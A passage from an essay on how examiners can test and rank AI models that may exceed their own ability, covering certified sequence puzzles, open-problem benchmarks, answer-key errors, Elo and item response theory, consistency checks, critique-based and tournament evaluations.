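*Kt*(*x*) = min [length of *p* in bits + log₂(running time of *p* in steps)]

The sum corresponds to the work a systematic search takes. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible programs of 20 bits. If the right one takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, steps, then running every program for that long takes about 2³⁰ steps, and *Kt* is 20 + 10 = 30. Each extra bit of *Kt* doubles the search, so an item with a *Kt* of 40 takes about a thousand times as much work as one with a *Kt* of 30.

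Hernández-Orallo replaces the programs with English descriptions, and the computer that runs them with a small AI language model, the reference model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. A token with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits to the program's length and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10, so an ordinary phrase is a shorter program than an odd one. The running time is the number of tokens the model uses to work out the continuation. The beginning of the sequence comes before the description in the model's input, so the description needs to supply only what those terms don't already suggest.

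The main reference model was Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and is much weaker than the leading models. Without a hint, it could not continue the months sequence, because it treated the letters as numbers and looked for differences between them. With the hint "Month names reversed", it got the next 20 terms right. The hint contributes 39.5 bits to the item's difficulty, and the 1,792 tokens the model used contribute log₂ 1,792, or 10.8 bits, for a total of about 50 bits.

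Hernández-Orallo calls this step certification. It confirms that even a weak model can get from the visible terms to the planted answer with enough help. The smallest amount of help found to work sets the difficulty.

### Ruling out rival rules

To exclude items like "1, 2, 4", the test requires that no rival rule of similar length fits the visible terms and then continues differently. Length is measured in bits with Qwen3-14B as the reference model, and "similar" means up to about 21 bits longer than the intended rule. Adding an exception to a rule takes about that many bits, so "the same rule, except that the sixth term is 100" doesn't count as a rival. If a real rival falls within the margin, the examinee sees more terms, which either contradict the rival or make it longer to state. The full months rule takes 128 bits and its shortest rival takes 160, so five terms were enough.

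This requirement doesn't prevent every dispute. Another item takes terms in turn from Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. The 13 visible terms include sweet, sour, salty and bitter, and the key gives umami as the next taste. Someone who learnt at school that there are only four tastes would start the list again and answer "sweet". The four-taste rule was too complex, as measured with Qwen3-14B, to count as a rival, yet the model itself answered "sweet" until it was given a hint that there are five tastes. An examinee who gave that answer could fairly complain of a false rejection.

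### What happened when models took the test

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, wrote 151 items and consistently reproduced the same sequence for 107 of them when it ran the rule again. Qwen3-14B's estimates left 71 items without a close rival, and it certified 51 of these. Hernández-Orallo gave each item to 12 AI models three times and counted an attempt as correct only if all five terms were right.

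Gemini 3.6 Flash also took the test, without seeing the rules it had written, and succeeded on 54 percent of its attempts at the 71 items. It had therefore set many questions that it could not reliably answer, which no examiner can usefully do if the answer-key argument is right.

Success fell as difficulty rose on the 51 certified items, with a rank correlation of −0.79. A correlation of −1 would mean that success fell with every increase in difficulty.

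One of the hardest items combines snooker balls with arithmetic. The fourth ball is brown, which is worth 4 points. Multiplying the points by the position, 4, gives 16, and squaring that gives 256. The digits of 256 add up to 13, adding the position gives 17, and reversing the digits gives 71. An even result would be halved, but 71 is odd, so the fourth term is "brown 71". Anyone with a pocket calculator can follow these steps and write the answer key. The examinees saw 60 terms and mostly continued the colours correctly, but none of the 36 attempts got all the numbers right. Qwen3-14B could continue the sequence only when it had the whole rule, so the item's difficulty is about 303 bits.

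The strongest examinee was GPT-5.6 Sol. A curve fitted to its results falls below a one-third chance of success at 190 bits, and the hardest item measures 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo takes the range between these values as evidence that a weak reference model can be used to certify items beyond the best current examinees. But the range contains only 10 items. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2 of them on most of its attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from 3 to 56 percent. All six of the strongest models failed the same seven items on most attempts, so the items are clearly hard, but 10 are too few for an exact measurement.

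It is also unclear how much of the result depends on Levin's formula. The number of characters in Gemini's original rule correlates with success at −0.68, not far from the −0.79 for *Kt*, and leaving the running time out of *Kt* gives −0.78. The formula may be more useful on items that take much longer to work out.

The examiner also cannot be too weak. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as the reference model, Hernández-Orallo could certify only 32 items. None exceeded 190 bits on that model's scale, and the strongest examinees still got at least 80 percent of the hardest group right. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which wrote the rules, was close in ability to the best examinee, whose success rate on the 71 items was 59 percent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a rule-writer much less able than the examinee.

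A more able examinee may also find an easier way to the answer than the one the examiner built into the question. One rule used doubling and remainders to produce a list of chemical elements, and had a measured difficulty of 201 bits. But the examinees saw 60 terms, enough to notice that each block of eight elements appears twice, so they could copy the next five terms without working out the rule. The examiner knows one route to the answer and can only estimate how hard the easiest one is. The further the examinee is above the examiner in ability, the more likely it is to find a shortcut he missed.

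So far the evidence comes from one preprint, and the test contains only sequences, most of them based on Western culture. But across ten of the models, its estimates of ability correlate at 0.87 with a broader index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

### Problems nobody has solved

An examiner doesn't need to know the answer to a question if a solution is easy enough to check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test that Epoch made from 68 conjectures which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of them open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, picked the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. The examinee has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a computer can check the proof and the examiner doesn't have to know whether the conjecture is true.

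The oldest of these problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in 2026 by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

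That disproof came from an extra attempt with a larger budget. In the official test, five AI models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures and the other four models resolved none. With further attempts and more money, Astra's total rose to five. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 by 29 October. Many of those solutions don't count towards any model's score because they came from OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, not from runs under the test's budget and rules.

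Two out of 68 is a low score, but it establishes an impressive minimum, since Bloom chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. It is a poor basis for measurement because the four models that scored zero may differ greatly in ability, and nobody knows in advance how hard an open problem is. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that some of their problems may have surprisingly simple solutions. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and proved another in only one of three, which suggests that the second is harder for Astra, but the examiner could learn this only from the results. C-test ONE, by contrast, gives each item a difficulty before any examinee has seen it.

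A failure is also hard to interpret, because the examinee may have found a good argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem. The written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the Lean version had to prove a deep result that the written proof could cite.

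Some tests of open problems ask for an object, such as a network with certain properties, instead of a proof, and a program checks each submission. If no such object exists, nobody can solve the problem. Epoch estimates that no such object exists for 10 to 40 percent of the problems in one of its tests. If 40 percent is right, even a perfect examinee would score only 60 percent. The Erdős test mostly avoids this by accepting disproofs, although a conjecture might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

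An examiner can also wrongly believe that a problem is unsolved. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that the model had found solutions in existing papers that he hadn't known about when he listed the problems as open. Finding these papers was useful and showed skill in searching the literature, but an examiner who mistook it for original mathematics would have overrated the model.

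### Answers that arrive later

An examiner can set questions he cannot solve if the answers become known later, as they did for the novice who waited for the eclipse. Suppose a hospital has notes describing 200 patients on the day they arrived, and biopsies later showed what was wrong with each. A clerk with no medical training could rank two doctors by giving them the notes and marking their diagnoses against the biopsies.

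AI developers test programming in much the same way. SWE-bench uses changes that programmers made to real software. The examinee gets the software as it was before a change and has to make the change itself. It passes if the result satisfies a set of automatic tests. The examiner doesn't have to be able to write the code, because a programmer already wrote it.

However, whoever is being tested can already know the old answers. The clerk's test would be worthless if one of the doctors had treated the patients, and a model may have seen the finished software in its training data. OpenAI stopped using one version of the software test in February 2026, partly because of such contamination (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

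The automatic tests may also be unfair. Suppose the original programmer called a new function "total", and the tests look for that name. An examinee who was told only to write a function that adds up a bill might call it "sum" and fail with code that works. The blog Useful Machines reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4 percent). The share is probably lower in the whole set of 500 problems, because OpenAI picked ones that o3 had trouble with, but at least 16 percent of the set was flawed.

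OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI has since also audited SWE-bench Pro for flaws.

The 17 Erdős conjectures that people or AI systems have solved since August are now items of this kind. An examiner can give them to a model whose training data ends before August, knowing that each has a solution the model can't have memorised. A failure is then more informative than it was when the problem might have been impossible. But examiners can use these conjectures this way only for a short time, because developers will train later models on data that may include the solutions.

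### When the answer key is wrong

People who write questions near the limit of their own ability make mistakes, and they may badly underestimate how many. FrontierMath, another of Epoch AI's tests, contains original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Other experts reviewed each problem, but when Epoch had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 needed correction. Epoch later knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems and, to be cautious, assumed that 10 percent had errors.

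In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* was higher, with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42 percent in total. That is more than four times Epoch's cautious estimate.

Errors in an answer key can reverse a ranking, including when the key is an AI judge's answers. Suppose the key to a 100-item test has 10 wrong answers. An examinee who solves every item correctly scores 90. Another examinee gets 86 of the 90 items with correct keys right and makes the same mistake as the key on 6 of the other 10. That examinee scores 92, so the examiner ranks the weaker examinee first.

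Anyone who scores above 90 on this test must have reproduced some of the answer key's errors, either by making the same mistakes or by having seen the key. The examiner doesn't know this because he believes the top score is 100.

Examiners often choose hard questions by keeping those that AI models fail. The Leipzig mathematicians, for example, could submit a question only if at most three of five AI models had answered it correctly. This method also raises the share of questions with wrong keys, and the better the model, the larger that share. Suppose an examiner drafts 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and keeps only those that a certain model fails. If the model solves 80 percent of the 950 sound questions, 190 of them remain. It will rarely match a wrong key, so nearly all of the 50 bad questions remain too and make up about 21 percent of the test. If a better model solves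 95 percent of the sound questions, only about 48 remain, and more than half of the test has wrong keys.

An examiner can also use the models' failures to find errors in the exam, as Stump and colleagues did in Leipzig. An early review by AI flagged 16 possible problems, and the organisers eventually removed three questions. In later rounds, Stump and colleagues corrected four more answers after comparing them with the models' solutions. Three of the corrected answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's, while the fourth differed from both the model's answer and the original key. The examiners could therefore still see that a disagreement with the key did not always mean the model was right.

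Checking only an examinee's disagreements with the key can bias the key towards that examinee, though. In the example with 100 items, suppose the examiner reviews the eight items on which the weaker examinee didn't match the key. The examinee got four of these wrong, and the key is wrong on the other four. The examiner corrects those four and never looks at the six errors in the key that the examinee shares. The perfect examinee now scores 94. If the weaker one was right on the four corrected items, it scores 96 and still comes first. If the examiner had reviewed the perfect examinee's disagreements instead, he would have found all ten errors, but he can't know which examinee is perfect. He can improve his chances by comparing the key with several examinees that tend to make different mistakes.

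Epoch's errors seem to have done less harm to the ranking. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, the corrections raised the scores but left the order of the models broadly similar. This makes sense because the answers are often large numbers or long formulas, and two solvers are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong one. Shared errors would be much more common on a multiple-choice test, which offers only a few wrong answers.

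In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 percent on the hardest section of the corrected FrontierMath, which leaves about one problem unsolved. A score that high is evidence that nearly all the answers in the corrected key are right, unless the model had already seen them. Outsiders can't completely rule that out, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Either way, that section can no longer show whether a later model is more capable than Astra.

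## Ranking agents without knowing the right answers

The arbiter of a chess tournament can rank the players without knowing the best move in any position. He only has to recognise checkmate, add up the points and prevent cheating. Contests like this avoid premise 1 of the answer-key argument, which holds that an examiner must tell right answers from wrong ones. They also suggest a reply to the prediction version, which claims that anyone who could predict a smarter agent's moves would be as smart as that agent.

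### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Yudkowsky gave this reply in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He compares Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, with "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for the title. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their levels apart. To guess either man's next move, he would pick the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he still expects Kasparov to win a game between them, and a draw or a loss would be evidence against that belief.

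His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he confidently expects to arrive. To expect this, he has to know where the friend wants to go and believe that the friend plans well and knows the roads. The method fails if he is wrong about the goal. For example, someone who didn't realise that Kasparov was letting a child win would misjudge both players.

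A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objected that coins behave the same way. Nobody can predict one toss, but anyone can predict that about half of a thousand tosses will be heads, and a coin is not intelligent. The commenter is right that a predictable result from unpredictable steps doesn't prove intelligence. Kasparov's wins are better evidence because a player who picked legal moves at random would lose to Mr. G practically every time.

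Since Yudkowsky can't see from the moves that Kasparov is better, he has to rely on the results of earlier games.

### Elo ratings

Chess federations turn results into ratings with a formula named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If the opponent's rating is *D* points higher than the player's, the player's expected score per game is:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

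Against an equal opponent, *D* is 0 and *E* is 0.5. Against someone rated 400 points higher, *E* is 1/11, or about 0.09. After each game, the player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual score and *E*. For example, a player rated 1500 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1700. If he wins, with a typical multiplier of 20, he gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points.

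Suppose this player, rated about 1500, wants to know which of two chess engines is stronger, one rated 3000 and the other 3600. If he plays them himself, by the formula he would score about 1 point in 5,600 games against the first and 1 point in 178,000 against the second. In a hundred games against each, he would almost certainly lose every one and learn only that both are far better than he is. But if the engines play each other and he keeps score, the stronger one should take about 97 points out of 100. If no games were drawn, it would win a best-of-five match more than 999 times in 1,000.

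He needs more games, but no more skill, to separate engines that are closer in strength. If the ratings differ by only 10 points, the stronger engine will score 51.4 percent of the points on average. If no games were drawn, he would need roughly 4,800 of them for that engine's expected lead to be twice the typical random error.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change its predictions. A rating of 3600 therefore doesn't show how close the engine comes to perfect play. Ratings from two groups of players are comparable only if the groups have played some games against each other. Engines mostly play other engines, so their ratings are only roughly comparable to people's.

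### Reading difficulty from who fails

An ordinary test can work like a tournament in which each examinee plays against each item, and a right answer is a win for the examinee. Item response theory uses this idea to estimate ability and difficulty together. In its simplest form, an examinee with ability *θ* answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly with this probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *θ*))

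This is the Elo curve in different units, with one unit equal to about 174 Elo points. When ability equals difficulty, the examinee has an even chance of answering correctly.

The examiner can estimate how much harder one item is than another without knowing how able anyone is. Suppose 200 people answer two items. Sixty get only item 1 right and 20 get only item 2 right. (The other 120 got both right or both wrong, so they don't help to show which is harder.) For an examinee with ability *θ*, the odds of a right answer are *e*^(*θ* − *b*₁) on item 1 and *e*^(*θ* − *b*₂) on item 2. The chance of getting only item 1 right, divided by the chance of getting only item 2 right, is the ratio of these odds:

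*e*^(*θ* − *b*₁) / *e*^(*θ* − *b*₂) = *e*^(*b*₂ − *b*₁)

The ability *θ* cancels out, so the ratio is the same for a beginner and a genius. Here it is about 60/20 = 3, so item 2 is harder by ln 3, or about 1.1 units. The same calculation can compare two examinees by counting the items that each solved and the other did not.

An examiner who can't solve an item can therefore still learn how hard it is, provided someone or something marks the answers. But if everyone fails an item, as with most of the Erdős conjectures in Epoch's test, the examiner learns only that it is harder than the rest.

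A fuller version of the model multiplies *θ* − *b* by the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply success rises with ability. If discrimination is zero, weak examinees do as well on the item as strong ones. If it is negative, weak examinees do better, which often means that the answer key is wrong. An examiner can use discrimination to find suspect items he couldn't check himself, though he will miss an error in the key that the best examinees share.

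*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) uses this version of the model to find questions that skilled people usually get right and computers get wrong. A badly worded question could also produce a large gap between the two, so the method checks whether the most skilled people disagree on the answer.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as an item with its own difficulty and estimates models' abilities from their scores. Two models can get comparable ratings even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they were tested on.

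### Scoring forecasts

Examiners usually score probability forecasts with the Brier score once the outcomes are known. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. One who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

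A forecaster can't expect to improve her score by exaggerating. If she believes the chance of rain is 70 percent and reports that, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she reports 100 percent to look more confident, she expects a worse score of 0.30.

Suppose one forecaster correctly identifies which events have a 70 percent chance and which have a 30 percent chance, and another answers 50 percent to everything. Their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.25, but luck affects individual questions so much that the examiner needs about 84 separate questions before the expected gap is twice the typical random error. Both forecasters also have to answer the same questions, because anyone can get a nearly perfect score on easy ones, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

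*On the universal definition of intelligence* proposes comparing agents by what they can predict, but notes that this is difficult with people and machines because people often make relative predictions, while an AI model is more likely to give a number. A farmer might predict a better harvest than last year's, and a model might predict 135 percent of last year's. If the harvest comes in at 110 percent, the farmer was right and the model was off by 25 points, even though it also predicted a better harvest. An examiner has to ask both the same question before ranking them.

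### Catching contradictions

Even without a game to referee or an event to wait for, an examiner can ask several related questions and look for answers that can't all be true. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The examiner needs a rule of the form "if the questions are related in this way, the true answers must be related in that way". Whenever the examinee's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

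For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. A forecaster who gives a team a 50 percent chance of winning the cup and a 40 percent chance of surviving the group stage has made an error, whatever the true probabilities are. The errors in the two forecasts must add up to at least 10 percentage points, but the examiner can't tell from the contradiction which forecast is wrong.

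Fluri and his colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and they checked these ratings against rules that a beginner can understand. For instance, if a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the rating. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the rating either.

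On 200,000 positions of that second kind, Leela's ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, the engine put Black's chance of winning at 68 percent, but this fell to zero after the engine's own recommended move, a blunder that gave White an opportunity for mate. Searching eight times as many positions before rating each board reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

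So an amateur can prove that an engine has made particular mistakes, even if it would beat him every time. But finding no contradictions doesn't prove that the engine made no mistakes. An engine that rated every position as a draw would pass all of these tests, and if he ranked engines by consistency alone, he would put it above Leela.

Fluri and his colleagues found much more obvious contradictions in the language models of 2023. GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse from one year to the next, which a record can't do. When GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail, adding a crime to a suspect's record sometimes made bail more likely. An examiner can see that something is wrong in the bail cases without knowing the right decision, but must agree that a longer criminal record should never help a suspect get bail.

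### Answers that survive criticism

An examiner can also recognise errors besides contradictions when someone points them out. Suppose a long proof relies on the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. It is true for *n* from 0 to 39, so an examiner who tries a few values will probably believe it. But if a critic tells him to try 40, he gets 1,681, which is 41 × 41. He can check this with one multiplication, without understanding the rest of the proof.

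Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a test on this principle. They call it Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, and in it an answer counts as right unless a critic can show a specific error. Eight AI models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which made 352 questions. The test then had two stages:

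1. The author of a question also had to answer it. If any other model showed that this answer was wrong, or that the question was badly posed, the question was out.
2. The other seven models answered each remaining question, and its author could accept an answer or name an error in it. The two models could then debate the alleged error for up to five turns each.

A panel of the remaining models voted on each alleged error. If the vote wasn't unanimous, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided. They spent about 90 hours in total and judged only the alleged errors, not the whole answers.

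Marro and colleagues calculated the rankings with a formula of the same form as Elo's. Each model got one rating for answering questions and another for writing them and finding errors in the replies. The answering ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results in three mathematics contests written by people. The agreement is good, but it comes from only eight models. The models also differed so much in ability that many sensible tests would have put them in roughly the right order. The four strongest were close together, and their order is the hardest part to get right.

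Marro and colleagues then replaced the human adjudicators with each of the models in turn. The new rankings had correlations of 0.98 to 1 with those based on human verdicts, even when the adjudicator was GPT-3.5, the weakest model at answering. AI judges do badly when they mark whole answers to questions they can't solve, but here they had a much narrower task. They replaced only the adjudicators, and the original critics had already found the errors and argued about them.

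The method depends on the critics' ability. If the agent that wrote a question misses a mistake in an answer, the answer counts as right. The results don't show whether an answer survived because it was good or because the critic was poor. That is why Marro and colleagues combined question-writing and criticism into one rating.

Marro and colleagues also checked whether surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, classified 160 of 3,779 pairs of answers (4.23 percent) as incompatible. If it was right, at least one answer in each incompatible pair is wrong. The rate was 14 to 18 percent in pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4 percent in pairs of leading models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. But strong models could also agree because they make the same mistakes, which comparing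 their answers would not reveal.

Critics can also reject an answer because it leaves out steps the referee needs to check it. This protects the referee from bluffing, but an examinee who is right but explains herself badly will lose the point. The method works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a critic can usually point to a specific error.

The two ratings had a correlation of 0.69, so the agents that answered best were not always the best examiners. Strange Loop Canon's *Introducing BenchBench* reports a similar result from an informal trial in 2026, in which several leading models tried to design a test that was solvable but hard for the others. Only GPT-5.2 succeeded, while later models, including GPT-5.5, struggled.

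Some tests have no outside judge. *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026) describes a game in which AI models write analogies and grade each other's for factual accuracy. Each model then gets two numbers, one as a writer and one as a judge, chosen so that multiplying a writer's number by a judge's number comes as close as possible to the grade that judge gave that writer. The calculation uses no outside facts, so a model would lose marks for a correct claim that most of the judges thought was false.

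### Weaker models that set the questions

The critics in Marro's experiment included models as strong as the ones they examined. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) tested whether a group of weaker models could tell two stronger ones apart. Each question is a short computer program, and the examinee has to predict its output without running it. Running the program gives the right answer, so the model that wrote the question doesn't have to know it.

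Suppose a program starts with 7 and repeats one step 50 times: multiply by 3, add 1 and keep the last two digits. The values go 22, 67, 2, 7 and then repeat. An examinee who notices this can find the answer, 67, in a few steps, while one who works through all 50 may make a mistake. The model that wrote the program may have done so without detecting the pattern.

In a full game, the models take turns setting questions for 50 rounds. Each question has to be different enough from the same model's earlier ones, and the model that sets it also supplies nine wrong options. The examinee sees the right answer alongside three of these, in several random arrangements, until its success rate is known to within about 5 percentage points. Gould and colleagues then rank the models with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

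GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5 set the questions for the main test. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then answered them, and Sonnet 4 did clearly better. The rankings hardly changed when the stronger models also set questions. This is direct evidence against the answer-key argument's conclusion that no test an examiner sets and grades can separate agents above the examiner's own level.

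All six models are now old, and the gap between the setters and the examinees was modest. A much weaker setter might write only programs whose output every strong examinee can predict. SKATE would also be useless with examinees that can run code, since they could run the program.

The strengths of the models that wrote the questions also affected the results. Gould and colleagues removed every question that the model that wrote it usually got wrong, which left none from Haiku 3.5. On the remaining questions, four of the other five models did better against their rivals on their own questions than on any other model's. A group of similar models could therefore favour an examinee that resembles them, or share a blind spot and never ask about it.

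### Telling agents apart

In March 2026, Dan Mitropolsky of MIT proposed in *What is Intelligence?* a way to rank agents without questions or answers. He starts from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, and replaces the person with any agent *B*. An instance of *B* talks to a stranger, which is either another *B* or an agent *A* pretending to be one. If *B* can't tell which it is, the result is a minimum, one of the four verdicts. *A* ranks at least as high as *B*, because as far as *B* can see, *A* can do everything *B* can.

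Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, ran 2,160 of these conversations between nine AI models. Ranking the models by their average success as imitator and judge gave an order broadly similar to those of established leaderboards. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 77 percent, and the small model Ministral 8B came last with 44.5 percent. Some models were much better at one role than the other. GPT-5.4 fooled its judges in 91 percent of conversations, but as a judge it was right only 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

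Failing to pass for *B* doesn't show that *A* is less able. If every copy of *B* knows a password and asks the stranger for it, even a vastly more intelligent *A* would fail. Mitropolsky and colleagues reduce this problem with a version that lets *A* talk to a copy of *B* beforehand, so *A* could ask for the password. After such a conversation, Gemini's imitation of Claude Opus 4.6 went from easy to detect to undetectable.

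The judges also relied heavily on style. In 88.5 percent of the conversations whose questions the researchers could classify, the judge asked about matters such as the stranger's identity, wording or formatting. The judge tested knowledge or reasoning without asking about any of these in only 7.2 percent. Most results held when the researchers told the judges not to use style, but some changed, especially when Claude was the judge.

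This method helps a weak examiner much less than refereeing a chess match does. Claude's success at detecting Gemini rose from 40 percent after one exchange to 90 percent after three or more, while Ministral almost never detected Gemini, however many exchanges they had. In a smaller trial with separate judges, Claude and Gemini could rank the other models, but the weaker DeepSeek and Qwen models could not.

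### Circular results

Rankings make most sense if, whenever *A* ranks above *B* and *B* above *C*, *A* also ranks above *C*. In the imitation games, the corresponding rule held only a little under 60 percent of the time at the strictest threshold. Chance may explain some of the exceptions, because each pair had only 50 to 80 trials and this threshold required the judge to do no better than a coin toss. The rule held more often with a looser threshold.

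Circles can also be real. Suppose *A* always beats *B*, *B* always beats *C* and *C* always beats *A*. If all three pairs play equally often, each player wins half of its games, so all three get the same Elo rating. The formula predicts an even match between any two of them, which is wrong for every pair. A referee can discover this by comparing the predictions with each pair's results, but no single list of ratings can represent the circle.

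Real chess is somewhere between this and a perfect order. A story quoted in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025) describes an Elo difference as the sum of many small differences in skill, most but not all of which point in the same direction. In SKATE, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash always answered one question correctly and Sonnet 3.5 never did, even though Sonnet 3.5 ranked higher overall.

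A relative scale can be made more informative by fixing some of its points with a measure outside the contest. In *Measuring Above-Human Intelligence*, Romero (2026) proposes defining levels of difficulty by the share of the world's population that would succeed, estimated from public tests such as the international school survey PISA. People could then interpret a model's rating without knowing the models it was compared with. But if no living person can solve an item, that share is zero, and the examiner has to go back to comparing the models with each other.

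A ranking also covers only the contest that the agents played. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper that argues against ranking all minds on a single scale, warns that excellent results on one type of task don't justify assumptions about others. Even within one game, the choice of opponents matters. Fluri and colleagues cite research in which simple strategies designed to exploit particular Go programs beat them, although those programs play better than any human. A referee who had watched the programs play only ordinary opponents could have ranked them correctly without discovering this weakness.

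## What a test result shows about intelligence

An examiner who has graded every answer accurately still has to decide what the score shows about the examinee. Each of the four verdicts depends on further assumptions about how the examinee got that score.

### What a success supports

Success on a test is evidence that an examinee has at least a certain level of ability if someone below that level would probably have failed. Luck is usually easy to rule out. Someone who guesses at ten questions with four choices each has about a one in a million chance of getting all ten right. But the examiner has to consider how many people took the test, because among a million guessers, it is more likely than not that at least one would get a perfect score.

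Leaked answers are a bigger problem. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model can solve a problem unaided, and an independent 10 percent chance that the solution was in its training data. Either would be enough for the model to succeed. If it does succeed, the chance that it could have solved the problem unaided rises only to 0.1/0.19, or about 53 percent. If the examiner wrote the problem yesterday and puts the chance of a leak at 1 in 1,000, a success raises the chance that the model could have solved it unaided to about 99 percent.

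The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is unusually strong evidence of ability because nobody could have leaked the answer to an unsolved problem. But Alpöge and Claude worked on it together, so it establishes a minimum level of ability only for the pair. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the formal proof to 76,000 lines, and the same limitation applies to that work.

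An examinee may also succeed because it knows a secret. A hash function turns a password into a string of characters from which it is practically impossible to recover the password. A simple program that stores a long random password can therefore answer the question "Which password has this hash?", while a far more intelligent agent without the password can't. The online article *general intelligence* argues that such cases don't make general intelligence meaningless. People can't reverse a hash, but unlike chimpanzees, they can work out how to launch space probes.

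Special-purpose methods are harder to rule out. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that US agencies and several technology companies urged a rapid move in early December 2026 to encryption that should withstand quantum computers, but was still waiting for the situation to become clearer. If somebody now posted the factors of a 2,048-bit key, an AI system could have found them by discovering a new algorithm. A large quantum computer could also have found them using an algorithm that mathematicians have known since 1994, even though it couldn't diagnose a patient or write a letter.

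Training for a particular test also casts doubt on the result. *General intelligence test*, a blog post, argues that a pass in Turing's imitation game would not be definitive if the developers had optimised the machine for that game. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) goes further, arguing that comparing the highest skill each system has reached doesn't compare their intelligence. It recommends comparing how efficiently systems acquire skills, and only when they start with similar built-in knowledge. If one student reaches a certain mark in Latin after a month and another after three years, the mark alone doesn't show the difference. An examiner using this definition also has to know how much the examinee practised, which an outsider often can't find out.

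If intelligence means success over a wide range of tasks, the speed of learning matters less, but the examiner still needs evidence of breadth. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently AI systems learn to solve unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on it, usually with fewer actions than people needed. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the test's organisers said such a score does not prove general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

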